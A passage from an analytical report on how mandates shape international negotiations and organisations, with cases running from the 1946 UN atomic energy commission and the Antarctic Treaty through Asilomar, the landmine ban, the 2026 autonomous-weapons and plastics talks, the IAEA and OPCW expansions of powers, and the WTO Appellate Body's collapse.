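The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to propose a UN commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. Its members were the 11 states then on the Security Council, plus Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. Under its terms of reference, the commission was to make proposals for exchanging basic scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and using inspection and other means to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

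In Moscow the Soviet Union had insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The commission could approve a report by majority vote, but the report then went to the Council, where any permanent member could veto it.

At the commission's first meeting, on 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production. Once the authority was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. A country that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out controls, with the veto kept in place.

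Only the United States had atomic bombs, so the order of disarmament and inspection mattered most. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, and Baruch's would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The terms of reference called for work in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next, but did not specify which stage came first, so both delegates could claim to be carrying out the mandate.

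Baruch's clause on the veto was probably within the mandate too, since the commission could recommend any safeguards. But the Soviet Union had accepted the commission on the understanding that it would be subordinate to the Council, where the veto applied. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American study behind Baruch's plan, thought the clause unnecessary because a vote was unlikely to stop a great power that had decided to build bombs.

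On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's proposals in the Security Council in June 1948. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test, and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952. Better terms of reference might not have saved it, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and it is hard to imagine the US Senate giving up the American monopoly first.

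### The Antarctic Treaty conference, 1959

In the 1950s, seven countries had claims to parts of Antarctica, and those of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to do so.

Scientists from 12 countries worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a joint research programme. In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other 11 governments to negotiate a treaty. Participation in the research was a convenient test for membership because it brought in all seven claimants and both superpowers without anyone having to rule on which claims were valid. It left out India, which had asked the General Assembly to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and 1958 but dropped the request both times.

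Diplomats from the 12 countries held about 60 private meetings in Washington before the formal conference opened there on 15 October 1959. They signed the treaty on 1 December. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, protects freedom of research, and lets the 12 and certain later members send observers into any station at any time. It could enter into force only when all 12 had ratified it, so any one of them could block it. The treaty took effect in June 1961, after all 12 had ratified it.

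Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty left sovereignty unresolved. Joining the treaty does not weaken a country's existing claim or oblige anyone else to recognise it. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The Soviet Union, for example, ran research stations inside the sector that Australia claims. Under article IV, those stations gave the Soviet Union no title to the land, and tolerating them did not weaken Australia's claim.

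The delegates went beyond the American invitation in one respect. Argentina pressed for a ban on nuclear explosions, and the treaty includes one. The addition hardly threatened anybody's mandate, because any of the 12 countries could have refused it.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted, but it is only a partly encouraging precedent. Antarctica had no permanent population, no industry and little proven military value, so the superpowers gave up less by accepting inspection there than they would have at home. The drafters also left out mining, which governments argued over in the 1980s before banning it in a 1991 protocol.

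### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. They also called for an international meeting.

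About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists whom Berg's committee had chosen from the United States and about a dozen other countries. The rest included a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety. One of them, David Baltimore, told the participants at the start that biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans were not on the agenda.

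The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and a few would have to wait. The scientists had no authority to impose these terms. The terms took effect because the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, wrote similar rules into its guidelines in June 1976. Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines, although many said they would follow them.

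The 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA succeeded by its own standard. Researchers largely kept to the pause on certain experiments, the National Institutes of Health issued rules within 16 months, and no disaster from the research has come to light. It is less clear that the rules prevented one, because the institutes began to relax them in the late 1970s after biologists concluded that they had overestimated the danger.

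Critics object to what the organisers kept off the agenda and to who was absent. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that by defining the problem as containment, biologists kept control of it and avoided questions about what the technology was for. Those questions resurfaced in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT until a panel of residents had reviewed them.

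Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques. But the participants could have done little about that programme, and they probably would not have reached agreement in four days if they had tried to address weapons. In 2008 Berg doubted that such a meeting would work as well for newer subjects, partly because so many scientists now work for companies.

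### Canada's exit from a consensus forum, 1996–97

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus. In May 1996, after two years of talks, they tightened the protocol on landmines but did not ban landmines.

Canada then invited governments to Ottawa that October. Fifty came as full participants, who had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban, and 24 came as observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised many of them by inviting everyone back to sign a treaty by December 1997, 14 months away. Canada had no mandate from any organisation and didn't need one. The only aim of the talks was a total ban on anti-personnel mines.

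Austria drafted the text of the mine ban treaty, and the formal negotiations in Oslo took under three weeks in September 1997. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, but the delegates never held one. The United States had wanted to negotiate in the UN's Conference on Disarmament, which, like the CCW, works by consensus. It joined the Oslo talks late and asked for several changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until it got those changes. In Oslo the other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

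China, Russia, India and Pakistan stayed out as well, so the treaty did not bind some of the largest armies and mine producers. Their absence mattered less for mines than it would for a weapon that only a few countries can build. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, among the worst affected countries, could join and clear their own land. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

Russia, which never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, has used mines heavily in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. A coalition can ban something quickly without its strongest rivals, but its members may withdraw when one of those rivals threatens them.

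### Autonomous weapons in the forum Canada left

The same convention has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Its members began informal discussions in 2014. In December 2016 they decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017).

Members have since renewed the group's mandate several times, and its task has moved slowly towards a treaty. They extended the mandate in December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In November 2023 they asked the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (decision reproduced in United Nations, 2025). This was the group's first three-year mandate, according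 to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, and members hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a later meeting that it had adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The report describes measures governments could take to respect the laws of war, such as limiting where and for how long a weapon operates and ensuring that it can be switched off. It also affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The ICRC wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones.

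The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could apply such a text at once and revise it as technology changed. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a new protocol drafted within a year, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. Human Rights Watch had also called for a one-year mandate in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), where it accused some states of using the consensus rule to prevent progress.

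InfoCom reported that the UN talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, after delegates had argued for hours over a few words. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the members settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

Switzerland's foreign ministry confirmed the same day that the states had agreed on "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument" to regulate these weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's press release. 日本時事新聞 gives more detail from the final document that the UN's disarmament office published. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must work by consensus. Its report, due at the members' meeting in 2028, is to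 recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is still open. She is right, and the new task of developing a text is a real advance on listing "elements". Delegates who develop a text together will be negotiating, whatever word the mandate uses. But because the word is "develop" rather than "negotiate", a government that opposes a treaty can take part without conceding that it is negotiating one, and can cite the wording as a reason to refuse if others try to turn the draft into a protocol in 2028.

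The members could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference. The final document does not say who objected, but diplomats told InfoCom that Russian objections to the rules had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. As a result, the conference never reviewed how well states were carrying out the convention itself, though that review is one of the reasons the conference is held every five years.

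### Plastics and the words "full life cycle"

On 2 March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member, asked for a treaty on plastic pollution. Members had proposed three competing drafts of the mandate. Peru and Rwanda wanted to cover plastic from production to disposal, Japan focused on plastic in the sea, and India preferred voluntary measures on single-use products. The compromise called for a legally binding instrument based on "a comprehensive approach that addresses the full life cycle of plastic".

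In ordinary usage, the life cycle of plastic starts when a factory makes it, or earlier, when somebody extracts the oil. About 100 countries therefore want the treaty to limit production. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit and want to concentrate on waste. Both sides can quote the rest of the mandate. It asks for provisions to promote "sustainable production and consumption of plastics", which sounds like a reason to discuss how much plastic the world produces. But it asks for this "through, among other things, product design and environmentally sound waste management", which sounds more like the American position.

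On the wording alone, the 100 countries have the better case for discussing production, because it would be odd to read a "full" life cycle as leaving out its beginning. But a mandate can cover a subject without requiring any particular rule on it, so the negotiators could consider production limits and reject them without departing from their instructions.

The negotiating committee was supposed to finish by the end of 2024. In Paris in 2023 it lost about two of its five days to a dispute over voting. The draft rules, which it was using provisionally, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and others objected. The committee recorded the disagreement and moved on, so nobody knows whether a vote would stand. Sessions in Busan in late 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty.

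The committee's new chair, the Chilean diplomat Julio Cordano, has relied on informal meetings of the heads of delegations. Representatives of 161 countries attended one in Bangkok in September 2026, according to ACN's *Presente delegación cubana en reunión sobre contaminación por plástico*. Greenpeace Thailand complained that the organisers had kept out journalists and civil society observers, Anews reported in *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Meeting in private makes it easier for delegates to make concessions but harder for outsiders to see who is blocking what.

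Cordano then wrote a guide for the next session. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* describes the guide's new article on the treaty's scope, which repeats the "full life cycle" sentence and adds optional wording that would exclude either the production of new plastic or just its volume. Senegal's delegate, Cheikh Ndiaye Sylla, replied that the 2022 resolution is clear enough to define the scope. The American plastics industry also cites the mandate, arguing that it is to end pollution, "not rewrite the rules on chemicals".

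The guide would also keep the treaty from regulating "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano says this exclusion does not cover plastic products. But most plastic comes from oil and gas, so a government could later claim that the raw material is a derivative, and the argument over scope would continue under the treaty.

Formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano told reporters in October that a deal was possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). The reactions to his guide suggest that he was optimistic. The EU has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste, and an adviser at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told KSL that the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list".

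### The six mandates side by side

| Talks | Convener | Who took part | Agenda | What could stop them going further | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | General Assembly, at the request of three powers | 12 states | Peaceful use, disarmament and inspection, in no fixed order | Veto in the Security Council | Deadlock; dissolved in 1952 |
| Antarctica, 1959 | United States | 12 states active in research there | Peaceful use and science; sovereignty set aside | Every participant had to ratify | Treaty in force since 1961 |
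| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Scientists | About 150 people, mostly biologists | Laboratory safety only | No power to bind; funders decided | Funding rules in 1976 |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | Canada | States that supported a ban; others could observe or join later | A total ban | Two-thirds vote; ratification | Treaty in force since 1999, without the major powers |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2014 | Members of the CCW | 128 member states | An instrument of undecided legal force | Consensus | Drafting until 2028 |
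| Plastics, since 2022 | UN Environment Assembly | Most UN members | A binding treaty on the "full life cycle" | Consensus, with a disputed right to vote | No treaty; talks resume in March 2027 |

### What ambiguity buys

Governments usually write an ambiguous mandate because they cannot agree on a clear one. The environment assembly fixed the legal form of the plastics instrument but left its scope vague. The members of the weapons convention are working on a fairly narrow subject but have left the legal form open since 2023. Each group postponed the question it found hardest to agree on, and that question has dominated its talks.

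That can be a sensible bargain. If Peru and Rwanda had insisted in 2022 on a mandate to cap production, the oil producers might have refused to open talks at all. Over four years of meetings, governments have at least learned where the others stand and drafted articles on less disputed subjects. But the postponement causes trouble later, because an unclear mandate gives each side grounds to accuse the other of breaking it. Sylla and the plastics industry both say they are defending the original instructions.

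The Antarctic Treaty can safely leave open the question of who owns the continent, because scientists can share it without an answer and article IV describes exactly what each government may do in the meantime. A plastics treaty cannot set aside the question of production limits in the same way, because leaving them out would give one side the result it wants. Before relying on an ambiguous phrase, a convener should ask whether the parties could carry out the agreement if they never settled what the phrase meant.

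With a narrow mandate, some of these arguments happen before the talks instead of during them. Canada asked states whether they supported a ban before admitting them as full participants, and Berg's committee ruled out weapons before the first session. This is partly why both meetings were quick. But the people left out could still object afterwards, and the excluded subjects remained unresolved.

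### Consensus, votes and changing forum

A consensus rule favours governments that would be content with no agreement. The United States and Russia can live without a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the other members have to offer terms that both prefer to the status quo. The chair therefore has to draft text that the most reluctant government will accept, which probably explains much of Cordano's guide.

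Voting would help the majority less than it might expect. If all 161 countries represented in Bangkok voted, a production limit would need 108 votes under the two-thirds rule, and about 100 countries support one. The supporters could win if enough undecided countries abstained, but treaty law would still allow the largest producers to refuse to join the treaty.

The split on autonomous weapons is much more lopsided. On 29 October 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the convention's members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. With that much support, the Assembly could open its own treaty talks, and some observers quoted by InfoCom think states should prepare for a process outside the consensus forum.

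States can also switch forums at the end of a negotiation. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Within a week its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The supporters had spent the negotiations trying to satisfy the United States, which voted in favour and signed but never ratified. Russia and China abstained, and China joined in 2020. Supporters of a treaty can therefore use a consensus forum to find out what the major powers would accept, then adopt the text by vote elsewhere if a few states block it. The drawback is that the text keeps the concessions they made while seeking consensus.

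Leaving also has drawbacks that depend on the subject. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's point of view that a protocol on autonomous weapons without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan but not limit its neighbours' arsenals. The problem is worse for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are in two countries. An AI treaty on the Ottawa model could be ready in a year but apply to almost none of the systems that prompted it, unless its members could use their markets or their control of chip supplies to influence companies in other countries.

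### What six selected cases cannot prove

These six cases are no more representative than other case histories. They exclude talks that never opened because governments could not agree on a mandate, even though those failures are relevant to whether the benefits of ambiguity outweigh its drawbacks.

Conveners also choose mandates based on how likely agreement seems. Canada could set a single aim because dozens of governments already wanted a ban, and that support might have produced a treaty under a looser mandate too. The atomic commission's task was vaguer but also much harder. The six cases differ in subject, decade, membership and voting rule, so nobody can work out how much each factor contributed to the outcome.

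The landmine talks come closest to an experiment, because governments dealt with the same weapon in two forums within two years. The consensus forum produced restrictions in May 1996, and Canada's process produced a ban in September 1997. But besides the voting rule, Canada also changed the aim, the deadline and the list of invitees, and a public campaign against mines was growing throughout. Nobody used the right to decide by a two-thirds vote, and Princess Diana's walk through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 may have helped the treaty as much as that right did.

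## Standing organisations whose powers grew, held or were cut back

An organisation created by a treaty can last for decades and meet problems its founders did not foresee. The IAEA gained new powers to inspect nuclear sites in the 1990s, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gained the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in 2018. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lost the ability to hear new appeals in 2019. The IPCC's job has changed little since governments founded it in 1988. It assesses climate research without telling governments what to do about it.

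### Two accounts of mandate drift

Political scientists disagree about why organisations outgrow their mandates. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, borrow a theory from economics in which a principal (here, the member states) gives an agent (the organisation) authority to act for it and can take that authority back. The organisation may act in ways its member states do not want, which the theory calls *agency slack*. It can work less hard than it should, or it can move policy towards its own preferences, which is close to mandate drift. States can screen, monitor and punish staff, but this takes time and money, so they usually tolerate some slack.

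Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion, the leeway that states choose to give, from autonomy, the independence that remains once states have set up their controls. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for results. A body with a loosely worded task can therefore still be tightly controlled, if someone is willing to monitor it.

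Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, object that this theory has to assume what an organisation wants. A lawyer has her own interests before a client hires her, but states create an international organisation and write its mission. They trace an organisation's independence to bureaucracy itself, because people defer to officials who apply impersonal rules, and officials know things their political masters do not. The UN's refugee agency shows how this can happen without anyone seeking a bigger budget. It works with a legal and practical definition of "refugee" that strongly influences who gets protection. Its staff came to see refugees as powerless by definition, so they did not think they had to consult refugees about sending them home.

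A government persuaded by Hawkins and colleagues would pay for audits and keep control of the funding. One persuaded by Barnett and Finnemore would also watch how the body defines its terms, because an office that decides what counts as a "serious AI incident" gains influence even if its formal powers stay the same.

*Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* describes how officials at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, moved into bioethics by recruiting outside experts, although the agency had no relevant expertise and the subject was closer to other organisations' mandates. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022) compares 16 UN institutions and finds two combinations of conditions that lead to slack. Both include staffing rules that favour the organisation, combined in one case with wide access to outside parties and in the other with extensive powers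 and a vague mandate. Sixteen institutions are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that founders need to consider who hires the staff as well as how the mandate is worded.

At the IAEA and the OPCW, bodies made up of member states approved wider powers for the staff. The serious dispute was between governments, whereas both accounts describe a conflict between an organisation's staff and its member states.

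### What the IAEA could do before 1991

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which checks that they do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Nearly all these agreements follow a standard text from the early 1970s. Each state must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declaration.

The standard text allows inspectors on routine inspections to go only to agreed points in a plant, and it limits the number, frequency and intensity of visits. If the agency thinks its information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover other places. For 20 years it made little use of that provision. Inspectors checked declared material at declared plants, one plant at a time, and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

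After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme. Part of it was close to research sites that the IAEA was already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that supervises the agency, reread the standard text and decided that the agency had a right and a duty to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Many people had assumed that it could verify only what a state chose to declare. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* notes that the Board and the General Conference of all members confirmed this right and duty in several decisions between 1991 and 1993.

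This reading had good support, although an organisation that finds a power in an old text just after a scandal deserves some suspicion. States accept safeguards on "all" their nuclear material in peaceful use. During the original negotiations, one government proposed limiting inspections to material that the state had reported, and the others rejected the idea. The provision on special inspections would also make little sense if inspectors could never look beyond the declared plants.

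A few governments have since challenged the reading, arguing that the early decisions concerned particular countries, such as South Africa and North Korea, and so prove nothing about the rest. But the agreements with those countries have essentially the same wording as everyone else's. Some critics accept that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared activity but deny that it may look for them, a limit that would make the agency depend on others to find the evidence.

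### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea's agreement took effect in 1992. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains that the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to plutonium that the government had not declared. Another government's satellite images also helped the agency identify two sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. The agency asked for more information and for access to the sites, but North Korea refused.

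In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, invoked the special inspection procedure to seek access to two sites in North Korea. The Board backed him without a vote and called the access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused again, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to honour its obligations. It did not impose sanctions, and the inspectors did not get into the sites.

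The Board had used its existing powers nearly to their limit. It could interpret the agreement, demand access under it and announce that a state had broken it, but it could not force the state to grant access.

### New consent for new access

In December 1993 the IAEA's staff began a programme to strengthen inspections, and by 1995 they had sorted the possible measures into two groups. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996) describes both groups in detail.

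Part 1 contained measures that the staff thought the existing agreements already allowed. Inspectors could take swabs and other environmental samples at places they were entitled to visit, such as uranium enrichment plants, where tiny traces can reveal undeclared work. They could also make some routine inspections without notice and ask for more information about closed plants. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, including a much wider declaration of each state's nuclear activities and access to places that might hold no nuclear material.

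The staff had drawn this line themselves, so they were judging the extent of their own powers. But they had to show their legal reasoning for each measure, and the Board "took note" of Part 1 on the understanding that the staff would consult governments about any concerns. Governments could still slow down Part 1. The agency sent a questionnaire to 59 states and two regional inspection systems, and had received 25 replies by the end of July 1996.

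Part 2 went to a committee open to all members. Representatives of 61 states began to work through a draft that July, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. It binds only states that conclude their own protocol with the IAEA. Governments also wrote a limit on the new access into the text. According to PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, the agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the additional information. It may visit selected places to check that a declaration is complete, but it may not routinely check every entry.

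The agency needed the protocol because it already had the right to look for undeclared material but had poor tools for doing so. A special inspection is close to an accusation, and no state welcomes one. The protocol lets inspectors ask for similar access as a matter of routine.

More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. But because a protocol requires consent, the states that others most suspect can refuse it. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the terms voluntarily for two periods and ended the second in February 2021. Inspectors then lost the additional access and had to rely on the older agreement.

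### The vote to name those responsible for chemical attacks

The OPCW oversees the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. Until 2018 its investigators in Syria could report that chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A separate team, which the Security Council had set up in 2015 jointly with the OPCW, did name those responsible, and blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, recounts that Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

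Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, in which every member state has a vote. More than 64 countries supported the request, according to *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). On 27 June 2018 the Conference adopted a British draft by 82 votes to 24. When members cannot reach consensus, the treaty requires two-thirds of those voting, which in this case was 71 votes. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that 26 members abstained and that all five proposed amendments failed.

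The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the organisation's staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but only in cases where its existing mission had found that an attack was at least likely and on which the earlier joint team had not reported. For other countries, the director-general may provide experts to help find the culprits only if a member state investigating an attack on its own territory asks for them.

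### Was the decision lawful?

The treaty does not mention naming culprits, so supporters of the decision relied on general clauses. Under these clauses, the Conference may take decisions on any matter related to the treaty and must act to promote the treaty's purpose, and the staff carry out functions that the Conference delegates to them.

The Russian Federation (2020) objected that a change affecting the essence of the treaty must follow the treaty's amendment procedure, under which a single vote against can defeat a proposal. It also objected that the decision intruded on the exclusive powers of the Security Council. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2018) had explained this objection by calling attribution a major element of the Council's power to coerce states.

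Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, also thinks the decision was ultra vires but gives different reasons. He concedes that finding out who carried out an attack is not coercion, so the Security Council has no monopoly on it, and that the organisation's broadly worded tasks might cover it. His main objection is that the Conference gave the job to the wrong people. Under the treaty, the staff verify and assist, and they pass doubts about compliance to governments on the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller supervisory body. The decision instead gave the staff what he calls a "blank cheque" to reach conclusions about guilt. He also distinguishes verification, which is about whether a state possesses chemical weapons, from attribution, which is about how it behaved in a war.

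That last claim is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which has a whole part on investigating alleged use. One paragraph in that part requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision cites this paragraph and nearly repeats its wording. It therefore extended a task that the staff already had, much as the IAEA's Board had done in 1991. Identifying who ordered a chemical's use still goes well beyond identifying its origin, and the treaty's negotiators did not clearly provide for it. But the treaty's clause on delegated functions does not list the permitted ones, and courts presume that an organisation's acts are lawful if they serve its purposes. On balance, the decision was probably lawful, at least in the limited form it took for Syria.

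Orakhelashvili's complaint about the blank cheque is stronger as a criticism of the design. The Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* reports that India voted against the decision partly because it would give the director-general, as an individual, "unprecedented and unchecked powers". The staff report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, but no body has to approve a finding before they publish it.

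No court has ruled on any of this. The OPCW could, with the UN General Assembly's permission, ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the majority in the Conference had already won and had little reason to risk an unfavourable one.

### What followed in The Hague

The opponents turned to the organisation's other procedures. In November 2018 members voted 82 to 30 against a proposal to curb the new role (The Moscow Times, 2018). Russia and its allies also opposed the money for attribution, so members had to vote for the first time on the budget, which had normally passed by consensus. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members approved the money, but that a conference to review the treaty ended the same month without an agreed document.

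The new team started work in June 2019. It had less access than the joint team before it, because the Security Council had ordered Syria to let that team go where it needed to, and the OPCW cannot give such orders. Syria refused to cooperate. The new team still found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reported that the Executive Council voted to endorse the finding and said it showed that Syria had not declared and destroyed its whole arsenal. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation. The Russian Federation (2021) told delegates that it was "truly a black day" in the OPCW's history.

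Russia lost the argument but remained a member, and in November 2023 it failed for the first time to win election to the Executive Council. In October 2025 its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, still maintained that any attempt to identify culprits was outside the treaty, according to TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025). The state news agency also quoted him, in *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization’s credibility*, as accusing the OPCW of overstepping its mandate by creating a body to investigate incidents and name those responsible.

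There is now a dispute over how far the power extends beyond Syria. The 2018 decision affirms the value of independent investigations "with a view to facilitating universal attribution". A paper from the OPCW (2025) argues that this sentence states a principle without giving the staff a task, and that members would never have agreed in 2018 to let the staff investigate in any country. On this view, only the member governments can extend the system. This reading is better, because the paragraph on Syria "decides" something while the general one only "affirms" and "underscores". But anyone who wants a mandate to grow can use sentences of this kind, so drafters who do not want that should leave them out.

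### The WTO's judges and the rule against new obligations

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of three people hears the case. From 1995 the losing side could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, three of whom heard each case. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject them, so no single country could block a ruling and the body worked much like a world trade court.

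As a safeguard, the WTO's rules on disputes state twice that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the trade agreements. The Appellate Body could consider only questions of law and had to finish each appeal within 90 days.

US administrations of both parties came to believe that the WTO's Appellate Body was ignoring the limits on its powers. In a February 2020 report, the US Trade Representative complained that it missed its 90-day deadline without asking permission, reviewed panels' findings of fact, gave opinions on questions that did not need answering, and let members finish cases after their terms had expired. The Trade Representative also objected that the Appellate Body expected panels to follow its earlier rulings, although the agreements do not make those rulings precedents.

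The most bitter argument was over *zeroing*, a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping (selling abroad for less than it charges at home). Suppose a firm charges $100 for a product at home and exports one unit at $90 and another at $110. On average it is not dumping. American officials would count the first gap as $10 and the second as zero, which would give a dumping margin of $10 on $200 of exports, or 5%, and justify an extra duty. The agreement on dumping does not mention zeroing, but it requires panels to accept a national authority's reading if the text permits more than one. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, reasoning that the comparison had to be fair and cover the product as a whole. The Americans saw this as a new obligation that they had refused to accept in negotiations.

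Defenders of the Appellate Body replied that judges have to choose between readings when a text is ambiguous, and that every choice disappoints somebody. Under the same rules, the dispute system is meant to provide "security and predictability", which would be difficult if each panel started afresh. Appeals had also become larger and more complicated than the founders expected, and governments themselves were filing the long submissions.

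The United States had a fair case on the deadline, which is a fixed number of days. Its reading on zeroing was at least respectable, since a WTO panel accepted one form of the practice in April 2019 despite the earlier rulings. But the rule against adding obligations could not settle the dispute. A government that loses can nearly always say that the judges have added to its duties, and only the judges had the authority to answer that claim. WTO members could have overruled them by adopting an official interpretation with a three-quarters majority, but they have never adopted one.

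### How empty seats closed the Appellate Body

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so one objection can keep a seat empty. The United States used this power in 2016, when the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it disliked rulings he had joined. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment.

David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, tried to find a compromise. His 2019 draft restated the 90-day limit and confirmed that rulings were not precedents and could not add obligations. The United States rejected it, arguing that the existing rules already included these points and that nobody had explained why the Appellate Body had felt free to disregard them.

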